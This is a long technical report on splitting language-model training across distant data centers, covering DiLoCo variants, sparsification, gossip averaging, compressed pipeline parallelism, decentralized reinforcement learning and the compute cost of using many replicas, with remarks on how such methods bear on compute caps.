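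A test of the full Streaming DiLoCo method used two replicas of a one-billion-parameter model, synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100). Over 25 billion tokens of training, data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing less often accounted for a factor of 100, and sending each value in fewer bits accounted for a factor of four. The final losses were almost identical, at 2.67 and 2.66. With unlimited bandwidth, either run would take 40 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, data parallelism would take 109 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 53 minutes.

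Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips computing 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively. Training a larger model involves sending more data, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time for sending. The simulation covered only the links between data centers and ignored delays inside them.

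The same changes would nearly eliminate waiting in the DeepSeek-V3 example. With 4-bit numbers, a full synchronization shrinks from 5.4 terabytes to 670 gigabytes. If the developer divides the model into 20 equal fragments, each exchange is 34 gigabytes and takes 27 seconds on the 10-gigabit line. With H = 100, the sites exchange one fragment every five steps, or 110 seconds. The link would be busy about a quarter of the time, and updates would arrive within two steps. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments had 4 billion parameters.

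Streaming also reduces DiLoCo's memory overhead. Data parallelism with AdamW stores three numbers per weight: the weight itself and two running averages. DiLoCo also stores the weight from the start of the round and the outer momentum, which takes 67% more memory. With streaming, a chip needs these extra numbers for only one fragment at a time and can leave the rest in cheaper memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the overhead on the chips falls to about 2%.

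### Sending only the largest changes

A site can also save bandwidth by sending only some of the numbers, a technique called sparsification. Simply dropping the small changes works badly. When Douillard and colleagues tried it with Streaming DiLoCo, quality fell much more than with 4-bit numbers. Many small changes in the same direction can matter as much as one large change, and a site that always discards them loses their combined effect.

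Error feedback fixes this by saving whatever a site doesn't send. Each site keeps a buffer with one number per weight. Every round, it adds the new changes to the buffer, sends the largest entries and subtracts what it sent. Suppose one weight changes by 0.001 every round, too little to be sent. If the buffer keeps 95% of its contents from round to round, the entry grows to about 0.008 after ten rounds and eventually becomes large enough to send.

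Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, used this idea without DiLoCo's long intervals. Each replica keeps its own momentum and divides it into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers. It then applies a transform, related to the one in JPEG compression, that concentrates most of the information in a few components. The replica sends the largest components and subtracts them from its momentum, which serves as the error-feedback buffer. Without the subtraction, the replicas kept sending nearly the same components at every step and learned less.

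DeMo sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637 when training a model with 300 million parameters, and 55 instead of 2,417 with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on three standard tests stayed about the same or improved. But DeMo still synchronizes at every step, so each site depends on constant contact with the others. Plain DiLoCo with H = 500 would send an average of under 5 megabytes per step on the larger model, though in large bursts.

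SparseLoCo, from Sarfi and colleagues at the company Covenant AI, combines sparsification with infrequent synchronization. They first tried adding sparsification to ordinary DiLoCo, but this failed even with error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum kept pushing the weights with the largest changes long after the sites had sent those changes, until the updates to those weights outweighed all the others.

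SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum and relies on the error-feedback buffer, which also carries information from earlier rounds. To check whether the buffer could replace the momentum, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and removed the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every round. The loss hardly changed, from 2.760 to 2.761.

The comparison used a model with 512 million parameters and eight replicas. The percentages are the share of the numbers that each replica sends. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of synchronizations.

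| Method | Message | Synchronizations | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78%, 8-bit | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12%, 2-bit | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 0.78%, 2-bit | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism with about one-nine-hundredth of the traffic when it sent 3.12% of the changes to the weights. Two bits per change worked as well as 32, but one bit raised the loss to 4.79. Each change takes about 8.6 bits to send. Two of those bits hold the change itself, and the rest mainly record which weight it belongs to.

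Sending a larger share doesn't always help, because as the share approaches 100%, the buffer empties every round and stops acting as momentum, so the method behaves like plain averaging. With longer intervals between synchronizations, SparseLoCo also again has a higher loss than data parallelism. At H = 50, its best loss was 2.78, compared with 2.81 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data parallelism.

Sparse messages are also harder to combine. With ordinary DiLoCo, sites can pass pseudo-gradients around a ring and add them up along the way, so each site sends at most about twice the size of the model, however many sites there are. In SparseLoCo, each replica's message covers different weights. In the simplest version, every site has to receive every other site's message, so each site's traffic grows with the number of sites. This hardly matters for five sites and messages this small. If a model the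 size of DeepSeek-V3 compressed equally well, each message would be about 23 gigabytes and take 18 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter SparseLoCo run, much larger than these tests.

### Synchronizing only partly

The methods described so far apply the same update at every site in each synchronization, so every site must take part. The slowest link therefore delays the rest, and one failed connection can force the whole exchange to restart. In gossip methods, each replica instead averages its weights with only one or a few others, chosen at random, and information spreads through the group over several rounds. When replicas average in pairs, one round roughly halves the squared distance between the replicas and their overall average. *NoLoCo* (2025) is an early gossip method for language models.

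Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, combine gossip with averaging in the background. At the end of a round, each site takes an outer step with its own pseudo-gradient and immediately starts the next round from the result. Meanwhile, all the sites average their weights. At the end of the next round, each site applies its new pseudo-gradient to this average. The replicas start each round with slightly different weights, but no site has to wait if the averaging finishes before the round ends. To keep the replicas closer together, each site can also swap pseudo-gradients with one random partner before its outer step, but it has to wait for that exchange.

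They tested this by training eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, with H = 100. They used a simulator to estimate what share of the time the chips would spend computing if the connections between them were slow.

| Method | Perplexity | Time computing at 100 Mbit/s | Time computing at 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
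| Background averaging only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background averaging and random partners | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

At 200 megabits per second, training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks with background averaging alone and 29 weeks with DiLoCo. Background averaging alone produces a slightly worse model for the same number of tokens. A developer with 10-gigabit lines between data centers has less reason to accept a worse model for more speed, because Streaming DiLoCo already removes most of the waiting.

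Gossip doesn't necessarily reduce traffic. When 16 replicas average their weights around a ring, each sends 1.875 times the size of the model. In the method of *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a replica that sends its full weights to two random partners sends twice the size of the model.

*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds sparsification. In gossip, the replicas have different weights, so a change calculated by one replica may not fit another. SPICE sends the new values of selected weights instead of the changes, and uses error feedback to correct for what earlier messages left out. A replica can send 6.25% of its weights to two partners or 3.125% to four. Either way, it sends data equal to one-eighth of the model's size, a fifteenth of what the ring requires. In a test with 32 replicas, SPICE had a lower loss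 than the other gossip methods while sending less data.

The evidence for gossip comes from training runs that used far less compute than any threshold in current law. The SPICE test trained a model with 134 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The longest runs by Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

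## Uneven sites, models too large for one site, and reinforcement learning

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites, but it assumes that every site can hold the whole model and keep pace with the others. A developer that rents from five clouds may get different chips from each, and some will break during a run that lasts months. A small site may not have enough memory for the model. DiLoCo was also designed for pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, which spreads across sites differently.

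### Sites that differ or fail

In ordinary DiLoCo, one slow or failed site holds up all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from April 2026, describes a version that lets the rest continue. Each cluster, which Google calls a learner, trains one replica at its own speed and sends its updates to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. It does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips.

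As in Streaming DiLoCo, the sites synchronize the model in fragments. Google used 24 fragments and H = 24, so one fragment was due at every step. Each synchronization works like this:

1. The learners keep training. After every step, each one reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. In most of Google's tests the quorum was one.
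3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This is the grace window.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own copies and continue training.

The grace window adds no training time because a fragment is not due back until two steps later. If a step takes 10 seconds, the synchronizer has 20 seconds. If reaching the quorum and exchanging the fragment take 12 seconds, it can use part of the remaining 8 to wait for slower learners.

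The synchronizer gives more weight to learners that have done more work. A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose one learner processes 20 million tokens in 20 steps, while another, with half its chips not working, processes 10 million in 20 steps. The first counts four times as much as the second because it processed twice as many tokens in total and twice as many per step.

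Google also changed how the synchronizer averages the learners' changes. These changes point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plain average of M equally long changes is 1/√M as long as each one (a quarter as long with 16 learners). The synchronizer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, except in the layer that converts tokens into numbers. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

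In the main test, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using eight learners. It compared this with elastic data parallelism, which drops failed chips and continues with the rest, but has to pause the whole run each time it does so. The training ran on the order of a thousand real chips, but the failures were simulated. Google generated a schedule of failures for an imaginary system of 1.2 million chips, in which each chip failed once a year on average, or one chip every 26 seconds across the system. It then shrank the real batches to match the share of chips that would have been down. The figures for useful time below come from the simulation, and the benchmark scores come from the trained models.

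| | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic data parallelism, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data parallelism, 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The four models scored about the same, so the failures wasted time but did little harm to quality. The gap in useful time depends on the number of chips and, heavily, on the failure rate, which Google chose arbitrarily and describes as aggressive. Google's rule of thumb is that M learners lose about as much time as a single cluster with 1/M as many chips. Eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips have 150,000 each, and they reached 88% useful time, the same as a single cluster of 150,000. The rule also implies that a single cluster of about 19,000 chips would reach 98%. The run in the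 five-cloud example needs 23,400, so splitting it would do little for reliability. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips might use Decoupled DiLoCo for reliability alone, even on one campus.

Google tested uneven hardware by training a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added another 10% of random variation. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, they did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, that share rose to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchronizer often used an update from just one learner. Adding the grace window kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

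Learners can also join partway through a run. A new one copies the weights and AdamW's running averages from a healthy learner, then applies any updates it missed during the transfer. In one test, Google started with four learners and had twelve more available for half of the total computation. The extra learners shortened the run by 38%, compared with 20% under elastic data parallelism. A developer could therefore use spare capacity at several clouds as it became available.

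Decoupled DiLoCo performed as well as data parallelism for ordinary models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for mixtures of experts with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. It may need long runs to match data parallelism, since a 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1 on text) and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). Google has also tried the method with learners in different regions of the United States. The main test took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold.

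### Dividing the model between sites

Every DiLoCo replica needs enough memory for the whole model. At ten bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs 6.7 terabytes, the combined memory of 84 H100s. Each site in the five-cloud example has 4,700 H100s, which is more than enough, but memory does limit much smaller sites. A cluster just below the 1,280-gigabyte registration limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could hold at most 128 billion parameters, and a 24-gigabyte graphics card could hold about 2.4 billion.

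Pipeline parallelism gets around this by dividing the model across sites. A language model is a stack of layers, so one site can hold the first few, a second site the next few, and so on. The first site runs some text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second site. Gradients travel back from the last site to the first. To keep every site busy, the developer cuts each batch into small pieces, so the first site can start on the next piece while the second works on the previous one.

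The weights stay where they are, but activations for every token have to cross every link, and gradients of the same size have to come back. The developer can't save traffic by communicating less often, because a site can't start work until the previous site's activations arrive.

DeepSeek-V3 has about 7,000 activations per token at each boundary between layers. At two bytes each, training on its 14.8 trillion tokens would send 207,000 terabytes across a link in each direction. Over the 60-day run in the earlier example, that averages 320 gigabits per second. Streaming DiLoCo used a quarter of a 10-gigabit line for the same model.

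Larger models make this somewhat easier, for a reason that *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers to send. Doubling the width of a language model's layers roughly quadruples the computation per token but only doubles the activations, so chips spend more time computing for each byte they send.

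Ryabinin and colleagues measured this on Nvidia V100 chips with 500-megabit links. The chips were busy 18% of the time with a small model and 82% of the time with a model whose layers were as wide as GPT-3's. A delay of 100 milliseconds, about the round trip between continents, reduced the 82% to 60%.

Faster chips reduce the law's benefit because they finish each piece of work sooner and then wait for the network. In another test, 400 T4s, which are modest chips, processed 92% as much data as they would have with a perfect network, while 56 faster A100s processed 66%. Both results relied on 8-bit activations and on reusing the same weights in many layers, which increases the computation without widening the activations. With ordinary layers, the figures were 46% for the T4s and 32% for the A100s. A developer with H100s, which are faster still, would need better links or much stronger compression.

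SWARM can also cope with unreliable machines. Several machines hold each part of the model, and the system sends each piece of work to one of them, choosing faster machines more often. If a machine drops out, another with the same layers takes over its work, and machines can switch to a part of the model that has too few. Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a model for about four weeks on 400 rented T4s that the cloud provider could take back at any time. The model had 1 billion parameters, but because it reused its layers, it needed as much computation as one with 13 billion. It learned about as well as the same model trained with data parallelism on 128 A100s.

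### Compressing activations

Activations are harder to compress than gradients. When several replicas round off their gradients, many of the errors cancel in the average, but an error in an activation passes into the next layer and affects everything after it. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. When they compressed activations 100-fold with standard methods, such as keeping only the largest values, the model failed to learn properly.

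Pluralis Research's own method, which it also calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations it receives, so the activations at any point are the sum of a starting value, which depends on the token and its position, and everything the layers have added since. Pluralis restricts the layers so that what they add always lies in the same small subspace. In its main tests, each token had 4,096 activations, but 40 numbers were enough to describe a point in this subspace.

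A site sends these 40 numbers. The next site looks up a fixed part of the starting value in a table that every site stores, and adds it back. This recovers the activations exactly, with about a hundredth of the traffic. The gradients return in the same way.

Ramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 64 low-end data-center chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. The links ran at 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training was as fast as it was with the same number of chips in one region, connected by links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Without compression, the four-region run was 13 times slower. In a longer test with 640 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the compressed model had a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for an ordinary model.

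Although the site receiving the activations loses no information, restricting the layers may still make the model worse. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) compared models trained on the same number of tokens and found a much higher loss with Pluralis's method. With 1 billion parameters and only eightfold compression, its loss was 3.05, compared with 2.68 for uncompressed training (a perplexity of about 21, compared with 15).

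One proposal is to learn a separate subspace for each boundary between sites during training, instead of imposing one on the whole model. In a smaller model, a fixed random subspace captured about 36% of the variation that the layers had added to the activations, while a learned one captured about 80%. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way with eightfold compression had a loss of 2.72 and averaged 43.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.1% without compression.

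Janson and colleagues then doubled the compression to 16-fold by replacing groups of numbers with entries from a shared codebook. The loss rose only to 2.76, but the benchmark average fell to 32.4%, barely better than the score of about 31% expected from guessing. A low loss is therefore not enough to show that a compressed model works as well as an ordinary one.

In the DeepSeek-V3 example, 100-fold compression would reduce the traffic to 3.2 gigabits per second in each direction, which a 10-gigabit line could carry. Eightfold compression would reduce it only to 40 gigabits per second. So a developer that wants to divide a large model between distant sites needs the stronger compression, whose effect on quality is still disputed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralized pipeline training "now well established", citing a public run that used Pluralis's method. That seems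 premature for large models, since the examples Epoch AI lists have 7.5 and 8 billion parameters.

### Combining the two methods

A run can use DiLoCo between replicas and pipeline parallelism within them. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. A site with enough memory trains a whole replica. Smaller sites form groups that each train one replica, using Pluralis's compression on the links between sites. All the replicas synchronize every 50 steps.

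In a 512-million-parameter model, eightfold compression inside every replica raised the loss by 3.8% compared with SparseLoCo alone. Compressing only half the replicas raised it by 3.3%, and training that version on 20% more tokens nearly closed the gap, with a loss of 2.75 against 2.73 for SparseLoCo alone. Compressing every replica about 100-fold raised the loss by 8.1%. In a 1-billion-parameter test, eightfold compression raised the loss by 5.9%, more than in the smaller model, though the two tests also differed in batch size and number of replicas.

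These penalties are well below the 14% that Janson and colleagues found. The two papers share two authors, but their setups differed in several ways, including the optimizer. Obeidi and colleagues also simulated the speed of a 70-billion-parameter model divided among four sites. With eightfold compression and links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, the chips were busy more than 97% of the time.

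*AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) removes the waiting instead. Each part of the pipeline updates its weights without waiting for the others, so some of its gradients are a few steps old. The method compensates by estimating where the weights are heading. The replicas also average a random 5% of their weights in the background. This average is out of date when it arrives, so each replica corrects it by adding an estimate of how far its own weights have moved since. The method matched synchronized training for models with up to 1 billion parameters. It doesn't make activations smaller, so slow links would still need compression.

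### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question or programming task, and a program scores each one. Developers then adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts is much easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Each site needs a copy of the current weights but doesn't need to communicate with the other generating sites. It sends back text, and an attempt 10,000 tokens long is only tens of kilobytes. The largest transfer is the new weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 64 gigabytes, which takes 51 seconds on a 10-gigabit line. The same transfer takes 18 minutes for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

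In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites keep generating attempts with older weights while new weights arrive. The older weights are often two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI. The trainer can still learn from the slightly outdated attempts.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect trained with this method. The company started with QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and generate attempts at these problems, and Epoch AI puts the number of machines at over 800. Relay servers sent the machines new weights in pieces, so a machine could start downloading before a relay had the complete file. The finished model improved on QwQ-32B.

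Because the contributors were strangers, Prime Intellect had to check their work. Each machine sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with its attempts. A trusted machine could repeat the calculations up to 100 times faster than the contributor's machine had generated the text, because it could process the finished text all at once. This check caught contributors who used a different model or one that needed less compute. Prime Intellect also assigned problems by a fixed formula to keep contributors from picking easy ones.

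Only the generation was decentralized. Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own trusted machines, so they didn't need DiLoCo. But Epoch AI reports that the contributors' machines, which did the generation, used four times as much compute as the central ones. One reason is that Prime Intellect threw away groups of attempts that all scored the same, because they provided no training signal. For INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, the company did the reinforcement learning in one place.

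How much this matters for a frontier run depends on the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which developers rarely disclose. The table shows three possible shares for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that generation takes four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute, as it did in INTELLECT-2.

| Share for reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Updating weights | Generating attempts |
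|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

If half the compute goes to reinforcement learning, the developer can spread 40% of the run across clouds without DiLoCo or fast links between them. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per provider, the developer would still need at least eleven clouds, but several of them would only generate attempts. Each would hold a full copy of the model, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret could use only clouds it trusts.

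A cap that applies only to training might not count the compute used to generate attempts. To a cloud provider, this work looks much like answering users' questions with a finished model, and it lacks the regular traffic between chips that Heim and colleagues expect from large-scale training. An estimate of FLOP based on the provider's chip-hours would include this work but would be too high, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

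## How much efficiency is lost when a run is split

A developer that splits pretraining across sites needs more compute to get the same result, for several reasons. The replicas drift apart between synchronizations. Averaging many replicas produces a model that has learned less than a single replica would from the same text. Compression makes the updates less exact, and chips may sit idle during exchanges. If the sites have little memory, the developer may also have to train a smaller model than its compute could support.

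Idle time only makes the run longer, but the other inefficiencies make the model worse. Comparing them therefore requires a way to convert a model's loss into compute.

### What a higher loss costs

Developers get the most from a given amount of compute (C) by balancing the number of parameters (N) against the number of training tokens (D). The usual rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes from Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022. Under this rule D = 20N, so the 6ND formula becomes C = 120N², and a model twice as large takes four times the compute.

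Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the loss falls as models trained by this rule grow. For data parallelism they fitted

L ≈ 18.129 × N^−0.0953

where L is the loss. By this formula, lowering the loss by 1% takes a model about 11% larger, and so about 23% more compute. Small differences in loss are therefore expensive. The extra-compute figures below use this conversion. They are rough, especially for models trained on other data.

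### The DiLoCo scaling laws

Charles and colleagues, at Google, trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas. They set H = 30 and divided the total batch among the replicas. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They used the fitted trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

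The table gives the losses. The last column converts the gap between eight replicas and data parallelism into compute.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Extra compute, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 123% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 | 90% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 62% |
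| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 | 53% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 42% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 32% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 25% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | – |

DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism with each increase in model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, and from that size on, DiLoCo with two replicas does slightly better than data parallelism. With one replica, it does better at every size. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight replicas needs 25% more compute than data parallelism and 35% more than DiLoCo with one replica.

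Charles and colleagues fitted a separate formula of the form L ≈ A × N^α for each number of replicas:

| | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 18.129 | −0.0953 |
| 1 replica | 18.363 | −0.0961 |
| 2 replicas | 18.768 | −0.0969 |
| 4 replicas | 19.762 | −0.0992 |
| 8 replicas | 21.051 | −0.1018 |

With more replicas, the loss starts higher but falls faster as the model grows. By these formulas, four replicas should overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters and eight replicas at around 10 billion.

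With four replicas, DiLoCo did not overtake data parallelism. It needed about 6% more compute at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. The lack of improvement may be because Charles and colleagues didn't tune the two largest models directly. The formulas are too imprecise to settle the matter, since their prediction for data parallelism's loss at 10 billion parameters is 2.02, about 3% below the measured 2.09, while the gap between the methods is only 0.3%. The claim that DiLoCo improves with scale is well supported up to 2.4 billion parameters, but has little support beyond that.

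They also fitted one formula for any number of replicas M:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Here each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by 0.8%, whatever the model's size, so the formula cannot capture a penalty that shrinks as models grow. Another form, L ≈ A × N^(α + βM) + C, lets the number of replicas, M, change how fast the loss falls as models grow. Its average error in predicting the losses at 2.4 billion parameters was 0.25%, compared with 0.44% for the first formula. But its exponent changes linearly with M, so it gives nonsensical predictions for thousands of replicas. Charles and colleagues leave the right form as an open problem.

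When the batch grows past its best size, data parallelism's loss soon rises while DiLoCo's hardly changes, so at large enough batches DiLoCo has the lower loss with two, four and eventually eight replicas. Larger batches also mean fewer sequential steps, which lets more chips work at once. A developer in a hurry might therefore lose nothing by splitting a run. Tuning also takes fairly little compute, since the best outer learning rate depends on M and H but hardly at all on model size.

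### From eight replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI reads these results as meaning that going from one replica to eight is like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. That is close to the figure in the table for a model with 335 million parameters. Epoch AI then assumes that every further eightfold increase has the same effect:

10,000 ≈ 8^4.43, and 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A run with 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model, an estimate Epoch AI calls naive. Charles and colleagues' formula for any number of replicas gives about nine times as much. Both figures are extrapolated from experiments with at most eight replicas.

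Later experiments have used more replicas, though only with small models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports losses for up to 128 replicas with H = 30. The table converts these losses into compute, as a multiple of what data parallelism needs, and compares the results with Epoch AI's rule.

| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | 178 million parameters | 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
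| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 24 | – |

The rule fits the results at eight replicas but greatly underestimates the efficiency loss at higher counts. At 128 replicas, the 178-million-parameter model was only about as good as a conventionally trained model a fifth of its size.

Batch size explains much of this. The 178-million-parameter model used 524,000 tokens per step, so each of the 128 replicas saw only 4,096 tokens, or two passages of text, and its gradients were very noisy. Larger models train with larger batches. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would give each of 128 replicas about 490,000 tokens. This is one reason the penalty can shrink as models grow and still rise with the number of replicas. Another, according to Rahman, is that the replicas of a larger model follow more similar paths and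 so average better.

Even DeepSeek-V3's batch, though, comes to only 6,300 tokens per replica when split among 10,000 replicas, close to the share at which the small model did worst. Tokens per replica aren't the only factor, since the 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas did worse than the smaller one with 16, at about the same share. Still, an estimate of sixfold looks more optimistic than cautious for ordinary DiLoCo. Rahman's simulator also gives a larger efficiency loss than Epoch AI's rule, at roughly fourfold compared with 2.5-fold for about 100 sites, and between sixfold and sevenfold compared with 3.5-fold for about 600.

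### Why averaging costs so much

Most of the penalty measured in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) clearly came from something other than drift, which researchers have usually blamed. In one test, replicas averaged their weights after every step, which left them no time to drift. With 64 replicas, the loss of a 178-million-parameter model was still 9.6% higher than with data parallelism, compared with 11.4% higher at H = 30. The two tests used different outer optimizers, so the difference between these figures isn't an exact measure of the effect of drift.

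That cause is the inner optimizer, AdamW. Suppose two replicas calculate gradients of +3 and −1 for the same weight. Data parallelism averages them to +1 and applies AdamW, which moves the weight down. In DiLoCo, each replica applies AdamW to its own gradient. AdamW divides a gradient by its typical recent size, so in the simplest case only the sign matters. One replica moves the weight down, the other moves it up by the same amount, and the average is no change. Smaller batches per replica make the gradients noisier, so updates cancel like this more often.

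Belilovsky and colleagues therefore tried inner optimizers that adjust each weight matrix as a whole instead of one number at a time. The table gives the losses for a 512-million-parameter model.

| Inner optimizer | Data parallelism | 96 replicas | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2% |

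SOAP and SPlus spread the noise evenly over all directions, while AdamW concentrates it in a few, usually those where a small error degrades the model most.

With SPlus, 96 replicas did almost as well as data parallelism with AdamW. But a developer with one site could use SOAP, and the 96 replicas with SPlus need about 2.2 times as much compute as a SOAP run at one site. If both setups use AdamW, the 96 replicas need about ten times as much compute as data parallelism. SOAP and SPlus take more memory than Muon, but this matters less when each replica is spread over a whole cluster.

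In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Muon on a much larger model, with 15 billion parameters. With 16 replicas, the method performed nearly as well as with one, and it matched data parallelism with AdamW on standard benchmarks. Changing the outer step also helps. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes IsoLoCo, which weakens the few directions that dominate the averaged update. With IsoLoCo, the small model with 128 replicas needed about seven times the compute instead of 24 times. A good part of the replica penalty therefore comes from the choice of optimizer, and newer methods may reduce it further.

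The length of the run also matters. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the original DiLoCo experiment from random weights, with eight replicas and H = 500. After 88,000 steps the perplexity was 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism. But when they stopped at 44,000 steps, eight replicas did much worse than data parallelism, and four would have been better. Adding replicas doesn't speed up early training the way a larger batch does. In their workshop abstract, they warn that DiLoCo is "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for data parallelism, because it uses compute less efficiently in shorter runs. Frontier runs are much longer, which should reduce the loss.

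### Drift, compression and idle time

Drift also lowers efficiency when the sites synchronize rarely. In a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas, synchronizing every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised the loss from 2.950 to 3.008, a difference that would take about 50% more compute to make up. OpenDiLoCo's test with 1.1 billion parameters and four replicas shows the same pattern. Perplexity was 10.52 with data parallelism, 10.76 when the replicas synchronized every 125 steps, and 11.14 when they synchronized every 500.

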